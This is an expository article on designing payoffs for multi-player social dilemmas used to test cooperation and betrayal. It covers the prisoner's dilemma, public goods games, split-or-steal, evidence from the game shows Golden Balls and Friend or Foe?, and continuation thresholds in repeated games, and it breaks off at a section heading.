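# Payoff design in multi-player social dilemmas that test cooperation and betrayal

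## Social dilemmas and the payoffs that define them

In a social dilemma, each member of a group gains by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, but all of them end up worse off if everyone acts selfishly than if everyone cooperates. *Social Dilemmas* (Dawes, 1980), a review of psychological experiments, gives home heating as an example. Turning down one thermostat saves hardly any fuel and leaves one household cold, but if nobody turns the heating down, the fuel may run out for everyone. *Awareness in collective decision-making* (Ye, Zino and Cao, 2026) gives the example of overfishing in the north-west Atlantic, which brought each fisherman an immediate gain but ended in the collapse of entire fishing industries.

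Researchers reproduce this structure in games small enough to write down in full. They have had people play such games for points or money since 1950, and they now also test AI agents, including large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. The game's designer chooses the payoffs, which determine how much a player loses by cooperating and how much the others gain. A high rate of cooperation means little without those amounts, because when cooperating is also the most profitable move, even a player who cares only about its own payoff has reason to cooperate.

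### The prisoner's dilemma

Formally, a game has players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The best-known social dilemma, the prisoner's dilemma, has two players. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation devised it in 1950 and had two colleagues play it a hundred consecutive times. The mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the story that gave it its name. A prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and invites each to confess. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves a long sentence; if both confess, both serve a moderate one; if both stay silent, both get a token sentence. Staying silent is cooperation with the accomplice, and confessing is defection.

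With points in place of prison years, the game looks like this, Row's payoff coming first in each cell:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists write T (temptation) for the 5 that a lone defector gets, R (reward) for the 3 from joint cooperation, P (punishment) for the 1 from joint defection, and S (the sucker's payoff) for the 0 that a lone cooperator gets.

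If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection gives Row a higher payoff in both cases, so it *strictly dominates* cooperation. An action *weakly dominates* another if it never gives a lower payoff and sometimes gives a higher one.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. In the matrix, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect, because a cooperator can always gain by switching to defection. The switch raises the player's payoff from 3 to 5 if the other player cooperates, and from 0 to 1 if the other defects. When both defect, each gets 1, although each would get 3 if both cooperated.

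The dilemma requires every part of the condition T > R > P > S. Without T > R, a player has no reason to defect against a cooperator, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Without R > P, the players do no worse by both defecting than by both cooperating. Without P > S, a player has no reason to defect against a defector. When S is larger than P, the game is chicken, in which both players do worst when both defect. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with T = 4, R = 3, S = 1 and P = 0. In the borderline case P = S, defection still weakly dominates, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) calls the game a "weak PD".

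A further condition, 2R > T + S, applies when players meet more than once. The original matrix meets it, since 6 exceeds 5. If T rises from 5 to 7 and the other payoffs stay the same, two players who take turns defecting earn 7 and 0 alternately. Their average of 3.5 a round beats the 3 they would get from steady cooperation. An observer would score half their moves as defections even though the two are working together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the problem can also arise in a single round, because both players may then gain by choosing at random. With T = 7, if each cooperates with probability 5/6, each can expect about 3.08.

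Leibo and colleagues call T > R *greed* and P > S *fear*. They count a game as a social dilemma if it has either one, provided that R exceeds both P and S and that mutual cooperation earns more than taking turns defecting. *Fairness over Equality* (2026), which studies dilemmas whose players earn unequal rewards, also accepts greed or fear alone. Dawes requires defection to earn more whatever the others do, so a game must have both. His stricter definition seems better for a test of betrayal, because a player who defects only out of fear may be willing to cooperate with a partner she trusts.

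Designers can choose the sizes of the gaps between payoffs separately from the order of the payoffs. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* treats greed as T − R, fear as P − S, and the value of cooperating as R − P. These are 2, 1 and 2 in the matrix above, and a tester can change one of them while keeping the game a prisoner's dilemma.

### Games that resemble it

In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives these payoffs:

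| | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Row hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Row hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

R now exceeds T, so nobody gains by hunting hare when their partner hunts stag. Both players hunting stag is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. Cooperation can still fail if the players doubt each other. A hunter who thinks her partner is equally likely to hunt either animal expects an average payoff of 2 from hunting stag and a certain 3 from hunting hare, so she will choose hare even if she has no wish to exploit anyone.

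In pure coordination even the safe option disappears, and the players earn something only if they match:

| | Column picks A | Column picks B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row picks A** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row picks B** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Ye and colleagues use games of this kind to model conventions. The players' interests agree completely, so any failure to coordinate is a misunderstanding. The forum essay *Most Prisoner’s Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* describes a related game in which interests partly conflict. Two friends want to meet in a pub but prefer different pubs, so there are two good equilibria and the friends disagree about which to choose. The essay also argues that most situations people describe as prisoner's dilemmas are of these milder types, because the parties meet again, have reputations or can enforce agreements. This claim is about life outside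 the laboratory, and a tester can remove those conditions by running one anonymous round. The claim becomes relevant to her test if she adds rounds, since repetition can create cooperative equilibria that a single round lacks.

A constant-sum game goes wrong in the other direction. Here the two players always divide 4 points:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
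| **Row defects** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Defection strictly dominates, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but the payoff for mutual cooperation (R) equals the payoff for mutual defection (P). This is true of any symmetric game with a fixed total payoff, because the players split the same total equally whether they both cooperate or both defect. Cooperation adds nothing to that total, so a player who defects harms no common interest.

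### More than two players

Dawes uses two inequalities to extend the definition to groups. When m players cooperate in total, each defector receives D(m) and each cooperator receives C(m). A game of N players is a dilemma if it meets two conditions. First, D(m) > C(m + 1) for every m from 0 to N − 1, so a player always earns more by defecting than by cooperating. Second, C(N) > D(0), so each player earns more when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects.

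The standard example is the public goods game. Each of n players starts with an endowment e and puts some part of it, c, into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by r and divides the result equally among all n players, including those who put in nothing. A player ends with

e − c + r × (sum of all contributions) / n.

A point in the pool costs its owner 1 and brings her back r/n, while the group as a whole receives r. If r is below 1, contributing destroys value and nobody should do it, for her own sake or for the group's. If r is above n, each contributor gets back more than she put in and selfish players contribute everything. The conflict exists only when 1 < r < n. Experimenters set the multiplier in that range on purpose to create a dilemma, as *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) explains. (The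 Stanford Encyclopedia puts the lower bound at 2, but its calculation takes the surrendered endowment off the full-cooperation payoff a second time.)

Take three players with 1 point each and r = 1.5:

| Number who contribute | Each contributor ends with | Each keeper ends with | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | – | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 0 | – | 1 | 3 |

If all three players contribute, the pool of 3 grows to 4.5 and each receives 1.5. If one keeps her point, the pool of 2 grows to 3 and each player receives 1, so the keeper ends with 2. Whatever the other two do, keeping a point earns the keeper an extra 0.5 and lowers the group's total by 0.5. If all three keep their points for this reason, each ends with 1.

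Versions of this game written for language models differ in how much of the arithmetic they supply. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), four players receive 20 tokens in each of ten rounds. According to the instructions, each contributed token returns 0.4 tokens to every player, so r is 1.6. The model has to work out that each player gets 32 tokens if all contribute everything and 20 if all keep everything, while a lone keeper gets 44 if the others contribute everything. The three-player prompt in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) gives the multiplier and also the net result when everyone contributes and when only one player does. Odd choices are therefore more likely to come from a model misjudging its own interest in the four-player version than in the three-player one.

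Dominance also predicts people's behaviour poorly. Contributing nothing is the only Nash equilibrium of the public goods game, yet *Translucent Players* (2016) reports that people often cooperate even in single anonymous rounds with strangers, and that they do so more when the return per point is higher and when the group is larger. Dawes's explanation is that experimenters control payoffs but not *utilities*, the values that players themselves put on outcomes. The game may not be a dilemma for a player who cares about the others' earnings or about following a norm, even if its monetary payoffs form one. Adding players while r stays fixed also changes the incentive to contribute. With r at 1.5, a player who contributes a point loses a net 0.5 points in a group of three and 0.85 in a group of ten, so a tester who varies group size has to decide whether to hold r or r/n constant.

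Thresholds change the game more drastically. Ye and colleagues mention pools that pay out only once enough players have contributed. When the pool is one contribution short, a player may gain by supplying it, and defection then no longer dominates.

Dawes thought the repeated two-player game was a poor model of larger dilemmas. With two players, all the harm of a defection falls on one person, who knows who caused it and can defect in return. In a group, each person bears only a little of the harm, and the defector may remain anonymous. A player who defects in reply also harms the cooperators. If designers add a vote to a public goods game, the group can punish a single player by voting them out, which the plain game doesn't allow.

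### The example game

A small four-player game, the *example game*, joins contributions to votes and a final two-player choice. Its rules are these:

1. Each player receives 10 points and either contributes all of them or keeps them. All choose at the same time.
2. The organiser doubles the contributions, adds them to a pot and shows everyone who contributed.
3. Each player votes against one other. The player with the most votes leaves the game with only the points she kept; a random draw settles ties.
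4. The remaining three receive 10 new points each and go through the same steps, which leaves two.
5. These two play split-or-steal for the pot. If both split, each takes half. If one steals, she takes it all. If both steal, neither gets anything from it. Both retain whatever they kept earlier.

If everyone contributes in both rounds, the pot reaches 80 and then 140, and the two players voted out leave with nothing. If nobody contributes, the pot stays empty and the players finish with 10, 20, 20 and 20. Each round would be an ordinary public goods dilemma if the pot were divided equally, because the multiplier of 2 lies between 1 and the number of players. But only the finalists can receive any of the pot, so r/n no longer measures what a contribution is worth to the player who makes it. That value depends on the votes and on the last choice.

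The nearest real counterpart to the example game is *Golden Balls*, a British television show that ran from 2007 to 2009. *Split or Steal?* (van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler, 2012) analysed its payoffs. Four strangers talked and voted one of their number out, then did the same again, and the last two each chose to split or steal a jackpot. The jackpot came from cash amounts hidden in balls drawn at random, rather than from contributions as in the example game. Two stealers each went home with nothing, as did a splitter who met a stealer, so P equalled S and stealing only weakly dominated splitting. The labels "split" and "steal" don't always indicate these payoffs. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) uses them for a game that pays two stealers 1 point each and a lone splitter 0, with the same payoffs as the ordinary prisoner's dilemma in the first matrix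 above.

A tester has good reason to combine the parts, because the final choice alone yields one decision between two players with no past. Since earlier rounds came before the final choice, van den Assem and colleagues could ask whether finalists treated an opponent differently if she had voted against them or lied to them. Contributions add a record of what each player gave up while others were watching and could still vote her out. A test made only of the final choice would give the same score to a player who contributes twice and then steals as to one who keeps her points throughout and then steals, though the two behaved quite differently.

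The drawback is that single moves become hard to interpret. A player may contribute out of generosity, to win votes, or to build up a pot they plan to steal. Leibo and colleagues met a similar difficulty in simulated worlds where agents gathered apples or hunted prey, so they applied the word "cooperative" to whole policies (rules for acting in every situation) rather than to single moves. They sorted trained agents into cooperative and defecting types, matched them against each other, and checked the average payoffs against the inequalities. Both worlds were prisoner's dilemmas by this test, but a change in conditions that encouraged cooperation in one discouraged it in the other. A matrix can therefore summarise a long game correctly and still leave out what drives behaviour in it.

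### Defection and betrayal

A player defects when she takes the action that benefits her but harms the group, so defection can be identified from the payoffs. Betrayal is the narrower case of defecting against someone who had been given a reason to expect cooperation, usually a promise. Dawes describes an experiment he ran with McTavish and Shaklee in which groups of eight played once for money. Full cooperation paid each person $2.50, full defection paid nothing, and defecting always earned the defector $8 more than cooperating would have. Groups that could talk beforehand cooperated 72 per cent of the time, against 31 per cent for groups that could not, although talking did not change the payoffs. Some subjects asked to leave by the back door to avoid the people who had "double-crossed" them, a complaint about broken trust that the lost money alone does not explain.

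In the example game, a player who silently keeps her 10 points in the first round defects but betrays nobody. The same is true if she announces that she will steal the pot and then does. If she promises to split the pot and then steals it, she betrays the other finalist, though she earns the same points as if she had announced the steal. To tell these cases apart, a tester has to let players exchange non-binding messages, record those messages, and decide beforehand what counts as a promise.

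## The split-or-steal choice

The example game ends with two players choosing at the same time whether to split or steal a pot. If the pot holds V points, the payoffs are these, with Row's first:

| | Column splits | Column steals |
|---|---|---|
| **Row splits** | V/2, V/2 | 0, V |
| **Row steals** | V, 0 | 0, 0 |

In standard prisoner's dilemma notation, T = V, R = V/2, and P and S are both 0. The finalists also have whatever they kept in earlier rounds, but that adds the same amount to a player's payoff in every cell, so it doesn't affect her choice.

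### Two players

Suppose Row thinks Column will split with probability q. She expects qV/2 from splitting and qV from stealing, so stealing earns her an extra qV/2 on average. If the pot V is 140 points, that extra is 70 points when Column is certain to split, 7 when Column splits one time in ten, and nothing when Column is certain to steal. Stealing therefore only weakly dominates splitting.

Because stealing only weakly dominates splitting, the game has more equilibria than the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium exactly when at least one player steals for certain. If Column steals for certain, Row gets nothing whatever she does, and Column cannot improve on stealing. If both players split with some positive probability, each could gain by stealing for certain, so that is not an equilibrium. The equilibria therefore include the case where Row splits and Column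 takes everything.

A finalist who expects her opponent to steal can split without losing any money, so she may do it to look nice on television, as van den Assem and colleagues point out. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, cooperating with a defector would lower her payoff by P − S.

The payoffs also just miss the condition 2R > T + S, because both sides equal V. Two players who take turns stealing from each other therefore average V/2 each per round, the same as if they always split.

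For the same reason, a lone steal moves points from one player to the other without destroying any. The pair loses the pot only when both steal. If each player independently splits with probability 0.9, they collect 99 per cent of the pot on average. In the public goods game, by contrast, every defection lowers the group's total.

A player who cares only about her own points should steal from a pot of any size V. Greed (T − R) and the value of cooperating (R − P) are both V/2, so doubling the pot doubles them, but fear (P − S) stays at zero.

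### More than two players

When n players face a pot of V, each gets V/n if all of them split. If anyone steals, the splitters get nothing. A lone stealer takes V, but the designer has to decide what happens when several players steal. Under a *forfeit rule*, the stealers get nothing, and under a *sharing rule*, they divide V among themselves.

With four players and a pot of 120, a player who steals instead of splitting earns this much extra:

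| Others who steal | Forfeit rule | Sharing rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 90 |
| 1 | 0 | 60 |
| 2 | 0 | 40 |
| 3 | 0 | 30 |

When everyone else splits, the temptation is V − V/n under both rules. That is 60 for two players and 90 for four, and it approaches the whole pot as the group grows. If somebody else steals, a further steal earns nothing under the forfeit rule, so stealing only weakly dominates, and the equilibria are again all the combinations in which at least one player steals for certain. Under the sharing rule, a stealer always gets something, so stealing strictly dominates and the only equilibrium is for everyone to steal.

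Under the forfeit rule, a larger group raises the temptation but makes it less likely that everyone else will split. If each of the other players splits with probability one half, stealing earns on average 30 points more than splitting with two players, but only 11.25 more with four. Under the sharing rule, it earns 52.5 more with four players. If a tester finds less stealing in larger groups under the forfeit rule, the reason may be only that stealing earns fewer extra points there.

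The sharing rule has a worse problem, which is that it always pays out 120 in total, so the game is constant-sum and not a social dilemma. If all four players steal, each gets 30, the same as if all four split. One fix is for the organiser to remove half the pot whenever two or more players steal. Stealing still strictly dominates, but if all four steal, each gets 15 instead of the 30 they would get if all split. With two players, this version has T = V, R = V/2, P = V/4 and S = 0, which is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

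### What the finalists on *Golden Balls* did

On *Golden Balls*, 52.8 per cent of finalists split, though nearly all should have stolen if money were all that mattered to them. Van den Assem and colleagues had recordings of 287 of the 288 episodes, which gave them the choices of 574 finalists. Both finalists split in 31 per cent of episodes, one split and the other stole in 44 per cent, and both stole in 25 per cent. The jackpots ranged from £2.85 to £100,150, with a mean of £13,416 and a median of £4,300, and about half exceeded three months of median British earnings.

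Jackpot size mattered only at the lower end. For jackpots up to £500, 73.4 per cent of finalists split. The share fell to about 45 per cent as jackpots grew, with no statistically significant change above roughly £1,500. The paper's "big peanuts" explanation is that a few hundred pounds, though a large sum in a laboratory, looked trivial to people who had just had a chance at tens of thousands.

Their best evidence for this reading is that contestants' choices varied with a number that should have been irrelevant. Before the draw that fixed the jackpot, the host announced the highest jackpot still possible, which averaged £51,493. In the earliest episodes, doubling that figure while holding the actual jackpot constant was associated with a rise of more than 12 percentage points in splitting. The effect faded as the series went on, presumably because later contestants had watched the show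 and knew what a normal jackpot was. If a tester varies the pot within a session, players may likewise respond to the contrast between pots as much as to the points.

It is harder to explain why splitting levelled off at larger jackpots. If a fixed amount of money were enough to overcome each finalist's reluctance to steal, splitting should have kept falling as the jackpots grew. So either the reluctance grew with the amount a stealer would take, or many finalists were not weighing it against the money.

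Finalists also retaliated: those whose opponent had earlier voted to remove them were about 21 percentage points less likely to split. The estimate is rough because only 28 finalists were in that position, but the paper checks several other explanations. Votes from other players did not predict stealing, which suggests that the targets of votes were not simply less cooperative anyway. Finalists were also not significantly less likely to split with someone they had voted against, which is evidence against the idea that a hostile vote warned of a steal. When asked afterwards to explain their choice, no finalist used the chance to advertise that they retaliate.

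*Conditional cooperation*, the wish to cooperate with those who cooperate, received much less support. Finalists could not see each other's choice, so the test was whether they responded to things that predicted it. Among 20-year-olds, men were about 22 percentage points less likely to split than women, but finalists' choices did not differ significantly when their opponent was a young man. Finalists did split more often with better-educated opponents, though education was a weak guide to what an opponent would do. The results for pairs are consistent with this limited support. Both finalists split in 31 per cent of episodes and both stole in 25 per cent, close to the 28 and 22 per cent expected if the 574 choices had been matched at random.

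The finalists either did not care to match their opponent's choice or could not predict it. Van den Assem and colleagues favour the second explanation, since the response to hostile votes shows that finalists cared how an opponent had treated them. They also cite an experiment by Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven, whose subjects watched clips of a similar Dutch show and estimated how likely each contestant was to cooperate. The estimates for cooperators were only seven points higher than those for defectors.

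The 53 per cent rate may not be normal for people in general, because the producers chose contestants for their characters, the finalists had survived two votes, and about two million people were watching. How players responded to context is probably safer to generalise to other games than the rate itself.

### *Friend or Foe?*

The American show *Friend or Foe?* used the same payoffs but a different lead-up. Pairs of strangers built up a fund by answering trivia questions together, then each secretly chose "friend" (split) or "foe" (steal). The paper *Friend or Foe* (List, 2006) covers 117 of these games, with an average fund of $3,705. Half the players chose friend. In nearly a quarter of the games both players chose foe, forfeiting almost $100,000 in total.

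The size of the fund made no important difference in List's data. Oberholzer-Gee, Waldfogel and White (2003), in *Social Learning and Coordination in High-Stakes Games*, likewise found that almost half the players chose friend and that behaviour did not change between $200 and more than $10,000. (A 2004 draft by the same economists gives the share as 55 per cent in its introduction and 45 per cent later on. The lower figure fits "almost half", so the introduction may have reported the foes.)

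Two differences between the shows may explain why stakes didn't matter on *Friend or Foe?* but did on *Golden Balls*. Van den Assem and colleagues note that players on *Friend or Foe?* earned their fund by answering questions, so its size may be correlated with income or other traits that also affect cooperation. The jackpots on *Golden Balls* came mainly from a random draw, which makes them better evidence about stakes. The peanuts explanation may also apply. The largest fund in List's sample was $16,400, so a few hundred dollars perhaps looked less negligible than it did beside the larger jackpots on *Golden Balls*.

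Players partly chose their own partners, and List found that pairs who had picked each other were 23 per cent more likely to both choose "friend". Testers can remove this effect by assigning opponents at random instead of letting players choose or vote.

*Friend or Foe?* also gives better evidence of conditional cooperation than *Golden Balls* does, because the producers filmed the first 40 episodes before any had aired, while contestants in the next 65 could have watched the earlier ones. Oberholzer-Gee, Waldfogel and White (2004) compared these two seasons. In the first, a player's choice was statistically independent of her partner's, but in the second, the two choices matched more often. Men had been less cooperative than women in the first season. In the second, women paired with men chose foe much more often than before, while women paired with women did not. Players who had seen how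 others behaved seem to have begun to cooperate selectively. Van den Assem and colleagues looked for the same trend on *Golden Balls* and did not find it.

Better information does not necessarily help the players. Oberholzer-Gee and colleagues imagine a population in which half the players always steal and the other half split unless they think their opponent is more likely to steal than split. If players can't tell the two types apart, half of all choices are steals and three-quarters of the pots pay out to at least one player. If they can, the conditional players steal whenever they meet a habitual stealer, so three-quarters of all choices are steals and only a quarter of the pots pay out. A rise in the steal rate after a tester shows players their opponents' records therefore does not necessarily mean that the players have become greedier.

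### Promises before the choice

Finalists on *Golden Balls* talked to each other before choosing, but what they said was not binding. Van den Assem and colleagues counted a statement as a promise only if the speaker explicitly said they would split or would not steal. About 53 per cent of finalists made such a promise. They were about 31 percentage points more likely to split than those who did not, and promising was the best single predictor of the choice. The researchers do not conclude that promising caused finalists to split, because someone who already intends to split may be more willing to say so. They also report that on the Dutch show, promises were associated with cooperation when contestants volunteered them but not when the host had asked for them.

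The 31-point gap is an estimate for one typical contestant, a 20-year-old woman. If it held for everyone, about two-thirds of those who promised would have kept their word, and steals after an explicit promise would make up a little over a third of all steals. A tester who counted every steal as a betrayal would then report more than twice as many betrayals as there were.

The wording of a contestant's statement helps predict whether they will cooperate. *Malleable Lies* (Turmunkh, van den Assem and van Dolder, 2019) follows up the earlier study and classifies statements by whether they are conditional and whether they are explicit, rather than simply as promises or non-promises. "I will split if you split" is conditional. "I came here to split" is implicit, because it describes a past intention and leaves the listener to infer the rest. Contestants who made conditional or implicit statements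 were less likely to cooperate. The paper's explanation is that people dislike lying, so those who plan to steal prefer words they can later defend as true.

This makes it hard to decide what counts as a promise. Under a narrow definition, a player who speaks evasively and then steals hasn't broken a promise, whereas under a broad one she has broken a promise that she took care not to make. A tester can avoid choosing between the definitions by recording the two features separately and reporting the steals that follow each kind of statement.

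Opponents made surprisingly little use of this information. Finalists were no more likely to split when their opponent had promised to split, and the estimate is that they were 8 percentage points less likely to, at borderline significance. A decrease would make sense for a player who wants only money, because believing the promise raises q and therefore her gain from stealing. A conditional cooperator should become more likely to split, so averaging over both kinds of player could hide their responses.

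Earlier lies had no detectable effect either. In the first round, 41 per cent of the eventual finalists misreported the contents of their hidden balls, and 36 per cent did so in the second. The show revealed these lies to everyone, but opponents did not punish them in the final, and the liars were no more likely to steal. Van den Assem and colleagues compare such lying to bluffing at poker, and suggest that a vote provokes retaliation because it singles out one person, which a lie about one's own balls does not. Counting a player's false statements would therefore have been a poor way to predict betrayal on this show.

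### The contestant who announced a steal

Finalists usually promise to split. According to *Heart of Gold*, a blog post on game theory in the show, a finalist named Nick instead told his opponent, Ibrahim, that he would steal no matter what, and that he would give Ibrahim half the money afterwards if Ibrahim split. Ibrahim proposed that they both split, but Nick refused. They argued for about 45 minutes, most of which the broadcast left out. In the end, both chose split.

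If Ibrahim believed that Nick would steal, he had nothing to lose by splitting. The show would pay him nothing either way, but if he split, Nick might give him half the jackpot later. This depends on P = S. If the show had paid two stealers something, Ibrahim would have given up that sum by splitting. With a pot of 140 points and 20 points for each of two stealers, splitting would have a higher expected payoff only if he thought the chance of Nick sharing was above 20/70, or about 29 per cent.

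He also had to believe the threat. Let a be the probability that Nick steals, and r the probability that he shares if he does. Splitting brings Ibrahim half the pot if Nick splits, and also if Nick steals and then shares. Stealing brings him the whole pot, but only if Nick splits. Ibrahim does better by splitting when

a × r > 1 − a.

If Ibrahim is certain that Nick will steal, any chance that Nick will share the money makes splitting the better choice. If he thinks Nick is 80 per cent likely to steal, the chance of sharing must exceed one in four. At 50 per cent, even a guaranteed share would not make splitting better. The threat to steal therefore mattered more than the promise to share. It makes sense that Nick would not discuss a mutual split, because Ibrahim would have had a reason to steal if Nick had seemed willing to split.

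Brams and Mor (2019), in *How Lies Induced Cooperation in "Golden Balls"*, try to explain the outcome as an equilibrium. They rank losing to a stealer below mutual stealing, because it is humiliating, and so treat the original choice as a full prisoner's dilemma. A later radio interview with Ibrahim gives this ranking some support. When asked whether he would have split had he known that Nick was going to, he said "No, never." He preferred both of them leaving with nothing to being duped.

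In Brams and Mor's account, the announcement gave Nick two new strategies, stealing and sharing the jackpot or stealing and keeping it all. If he cared only about money and status, keeping it all would weakly dominate and both men would steal. If he also cared about being seen to act honourably, splitting openly would be his best choice. Brams and Mor conclude that Ibrahim's best reply was to split too. But their final payoff table gives Ibrahim a low payoff for stealing when Nick splits, although under the show's rules he would have taken the entire jackpot. If that outcome gave him his highest payoff, he would do better to steal, and mutual splitting would not be an equilibrium. They also acknowledge that they inferred Nick's concern for honour from the choice it is supposed to explain.

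A simpler reading is that Ibrahim responded sensibly to a false belief. He thought Nick would steal, and if Nick did, splitting was at least as good as stealing. Either man could have doubled his winnings by stealing instead.

Game theorists call a move a *commitment* when it removes or penalizes a player's own other options. Nick had no such move, since he was free to pick either ball in secret. He only persuaded Ibrahim that he had made up his mind. A reader commenting on the blog post *Best Negotiator Ever* (2012) remarked that Ibrahim could have tried the same thing. The two would then have been playing chicken, and both would have left with nothing if neither gave way. If Nick could have bound himself to steal and then share the jackpot, Ibrahim would have had to choose between half the jackpot and nothing.

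The episode also shows why scoring should not equate lying about a choice with betrayal. Nick lied about what he would do, but Ibrahim did no worse than if Nick had told the truth. If Nick had stolen as announced and then kept all the money, he would have been truthful about his choice but betrayed Ibrahim by breaking his promise to share. A tester can observe that kind of betrayal only if the game lets players transfer points after the final choice.

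### Greed, fear and spite

A steal does not show why the player stole. She may want the whole pot, or she may fear being made a fool of if she splits. She may also expect a steal and want to stop the other player from profiting by it, which does not reduce her own payoff when P = S. Some contestants on *Friend or Foe?* said they had needed the money, and others said they had chosen foe only because they wrongly expected their partner to do so.

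Oberholzer-Gee and colleagues put these feelings into the payoffs. A player who steals from a splitter loses an amount g through guilt, and one who splits with a stealer loses an amount d through dismay at being the sucker. With P and S left free to vary, a player who thinks her opponent will split with probability q prefers to split when

g − (T − R) > ((1 − q)/q) × (P − S + d).

The left side is guilt minus greed. If it is negative, she steals in the standard game whatever she expects the other player to do. If it is positive, she splits as long as she is confident enough that the other player will too. On the right, P − S and d are added together, so 20 extra points for mutual stealing have the same effect as 20 points' worth of extra dismay.

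Take a pot of 100 and two players. One cares only about points. The other would feel guilt worth 60 points and dismay worth 15. The table shows when each of them steals:

| Version | Both steal (P) | Lone splitter (S) | The points-only player steals if she puts the chance of a split | The guilt-prone player steals if she puts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 | 0 | above 0 | below 60% |
| Mutual stealing pays | 20 | 0 | anywhere | below 78% |
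| Lone splitter compensated | 0 | 20 | above 29% | never |

Raising P makes the guilt-prone player more likely to steal out of caution and hardly affects the points-only player, who was already stealing. Extra steals in the second version therefore suggest fear. Raising S removes the guilt-prone player's reason to steal, while the points-only player keeps stealing unless she expects the other player to steal. If a player who expects a split still steals after this change, the motive looks like greed. The tester needs to ask players what they expect, because greedy players steal when they expect a split and fearful players steal when they expect a steal. The third version works best as a single round, because T + S now exceeds 2R and players in a repeated game would earn more by taking turns stealing than by always splitting.

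Oberholzer-Gee and colleagues also use the model to estimate guilt in dollars. In the model, a player should split only if her guilt exceeds half the pot. Because the median pot for players who split was about $2,700, they infer that nearly half of all players felt guilt worth more than $1,350. That inference is too strong. Half of those who split were playing for less than the median, so the $1,350 bound applies to closer to a quarter of all players. The inference also assumes that everyone minds being the sucker. A player who expects a steal and does not mind loses nothing by splitting, even if she feels no guilt.

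Spite shows up most clearly in the third version. A player who expects her opponent to steal and steals anyway gives up 20 points to keep the opponent from getting 100, which greed cannot explain. By raising S in steps, a tester can find out how many points she is willing to give up. The tester cannot tell from that number alone whether she resents the opponent's gain or her own humiliation. To separate the two, the tester would have to change what the opponent wins by stealing when she splits, while leaving her own payoffs the same. If she starts splitting once the opponent has little to win, spite is the likelier motive.

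## Repeated rounds and the last round

Defecting in a one-round game has no later consequences. When the same players meet again, the others can respond, and a player who defects may lose more in later rounds than she gains now. This depends on the payoffs and on the chance that there will be later rounds. Experimenters usually set that chance directly. After each round, a random draw continues the game with probability δ, the *continuation probability*, and otherwise ends it. The game then lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, or four rounds if δ is 0.75.

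### How future rounds pay for restraint

Suppose both players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma follow a strategy called *grim trigger*: cooperate until somebody defects, then defect in every later round. If neither ever defects, each can expect

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

A player who defects in the first round gets T once and P in every round after that:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both totals by 1 − δ shows that cooperating is at least as good when R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, which rearranges to

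δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold for δ is 2/4, or 0.5. Because δ stays constant, a player with reason to cooperate in the first round has the same reason in the tenth. The threat is also credible, since neither player gains by cooperating alone once both are defecting.

Grim trigger is the harshest punishment available in this game, so if δ is below its threshold, no strategies can keep both players cooperating in every round. Milder punishments need a higher δ. Under *tit-for-tat*, a player cooperates first and then copies the other's previous move. An opponent can defect once, receive S by cooperating in the next round, and return to mutual cooperation. She gains T − R now and loses R − S in the next round, so deterring her also requires δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S), which is 0.67 in the same matrix.

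In two-player split-or-steal with a new pot of V each round, the tit-for-tat condition becomes δ ≥ 1, so tit-for-tat cannot deter a steal if there is any chance of the game ending. A player who steals one pot and then lets her opponent steal the next gets as much as she would from two even splits, and gets it sooner. Grim trigger is a stronger deterrent because a single steal makes her forfeit every later pot.

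With n players and the forfeit rule, under which several stealers get nothing, T is V, R is V/n and P is 0. The threshold is therefore

(V − V/n)/V = 1 − 1/n.

The size of the pot cancels out. A steal brings V at once, while splitting brings V/n a round and takes n rounds to add up to the same amount, so the game has to last at least n rounds on average. The other rules for dividing a pot among several stealers are less favourable:

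| Players | Several stealers get nothing | Several stealers share half the pot | Several stealers share the whole pot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | no δ is enough |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.86 | no δ is enough |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.89 | no δ is enough |

In the last column, joint stealing pays as much as joint splitting, so the players have nothing to threaten each other with.

Adding players raises the threshold less in a public goods game, because a lone defector can withhold her own contribution but cannot take everyone else's. With a multiplier of 1.5, the threshold is 0.5 for three players and 0.63 for ten, and it never exceeds 0.67.

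A pot that grows from round to round works like a higher δ. If each new pot is 20 per cent larger than the last, a δ of 0.7 has the same effect as a δ of 0.84 with constant pots. Random exclusion works like a lower δ, because it shortens the game for the player who is removed.

### Aiming retaliation in a group

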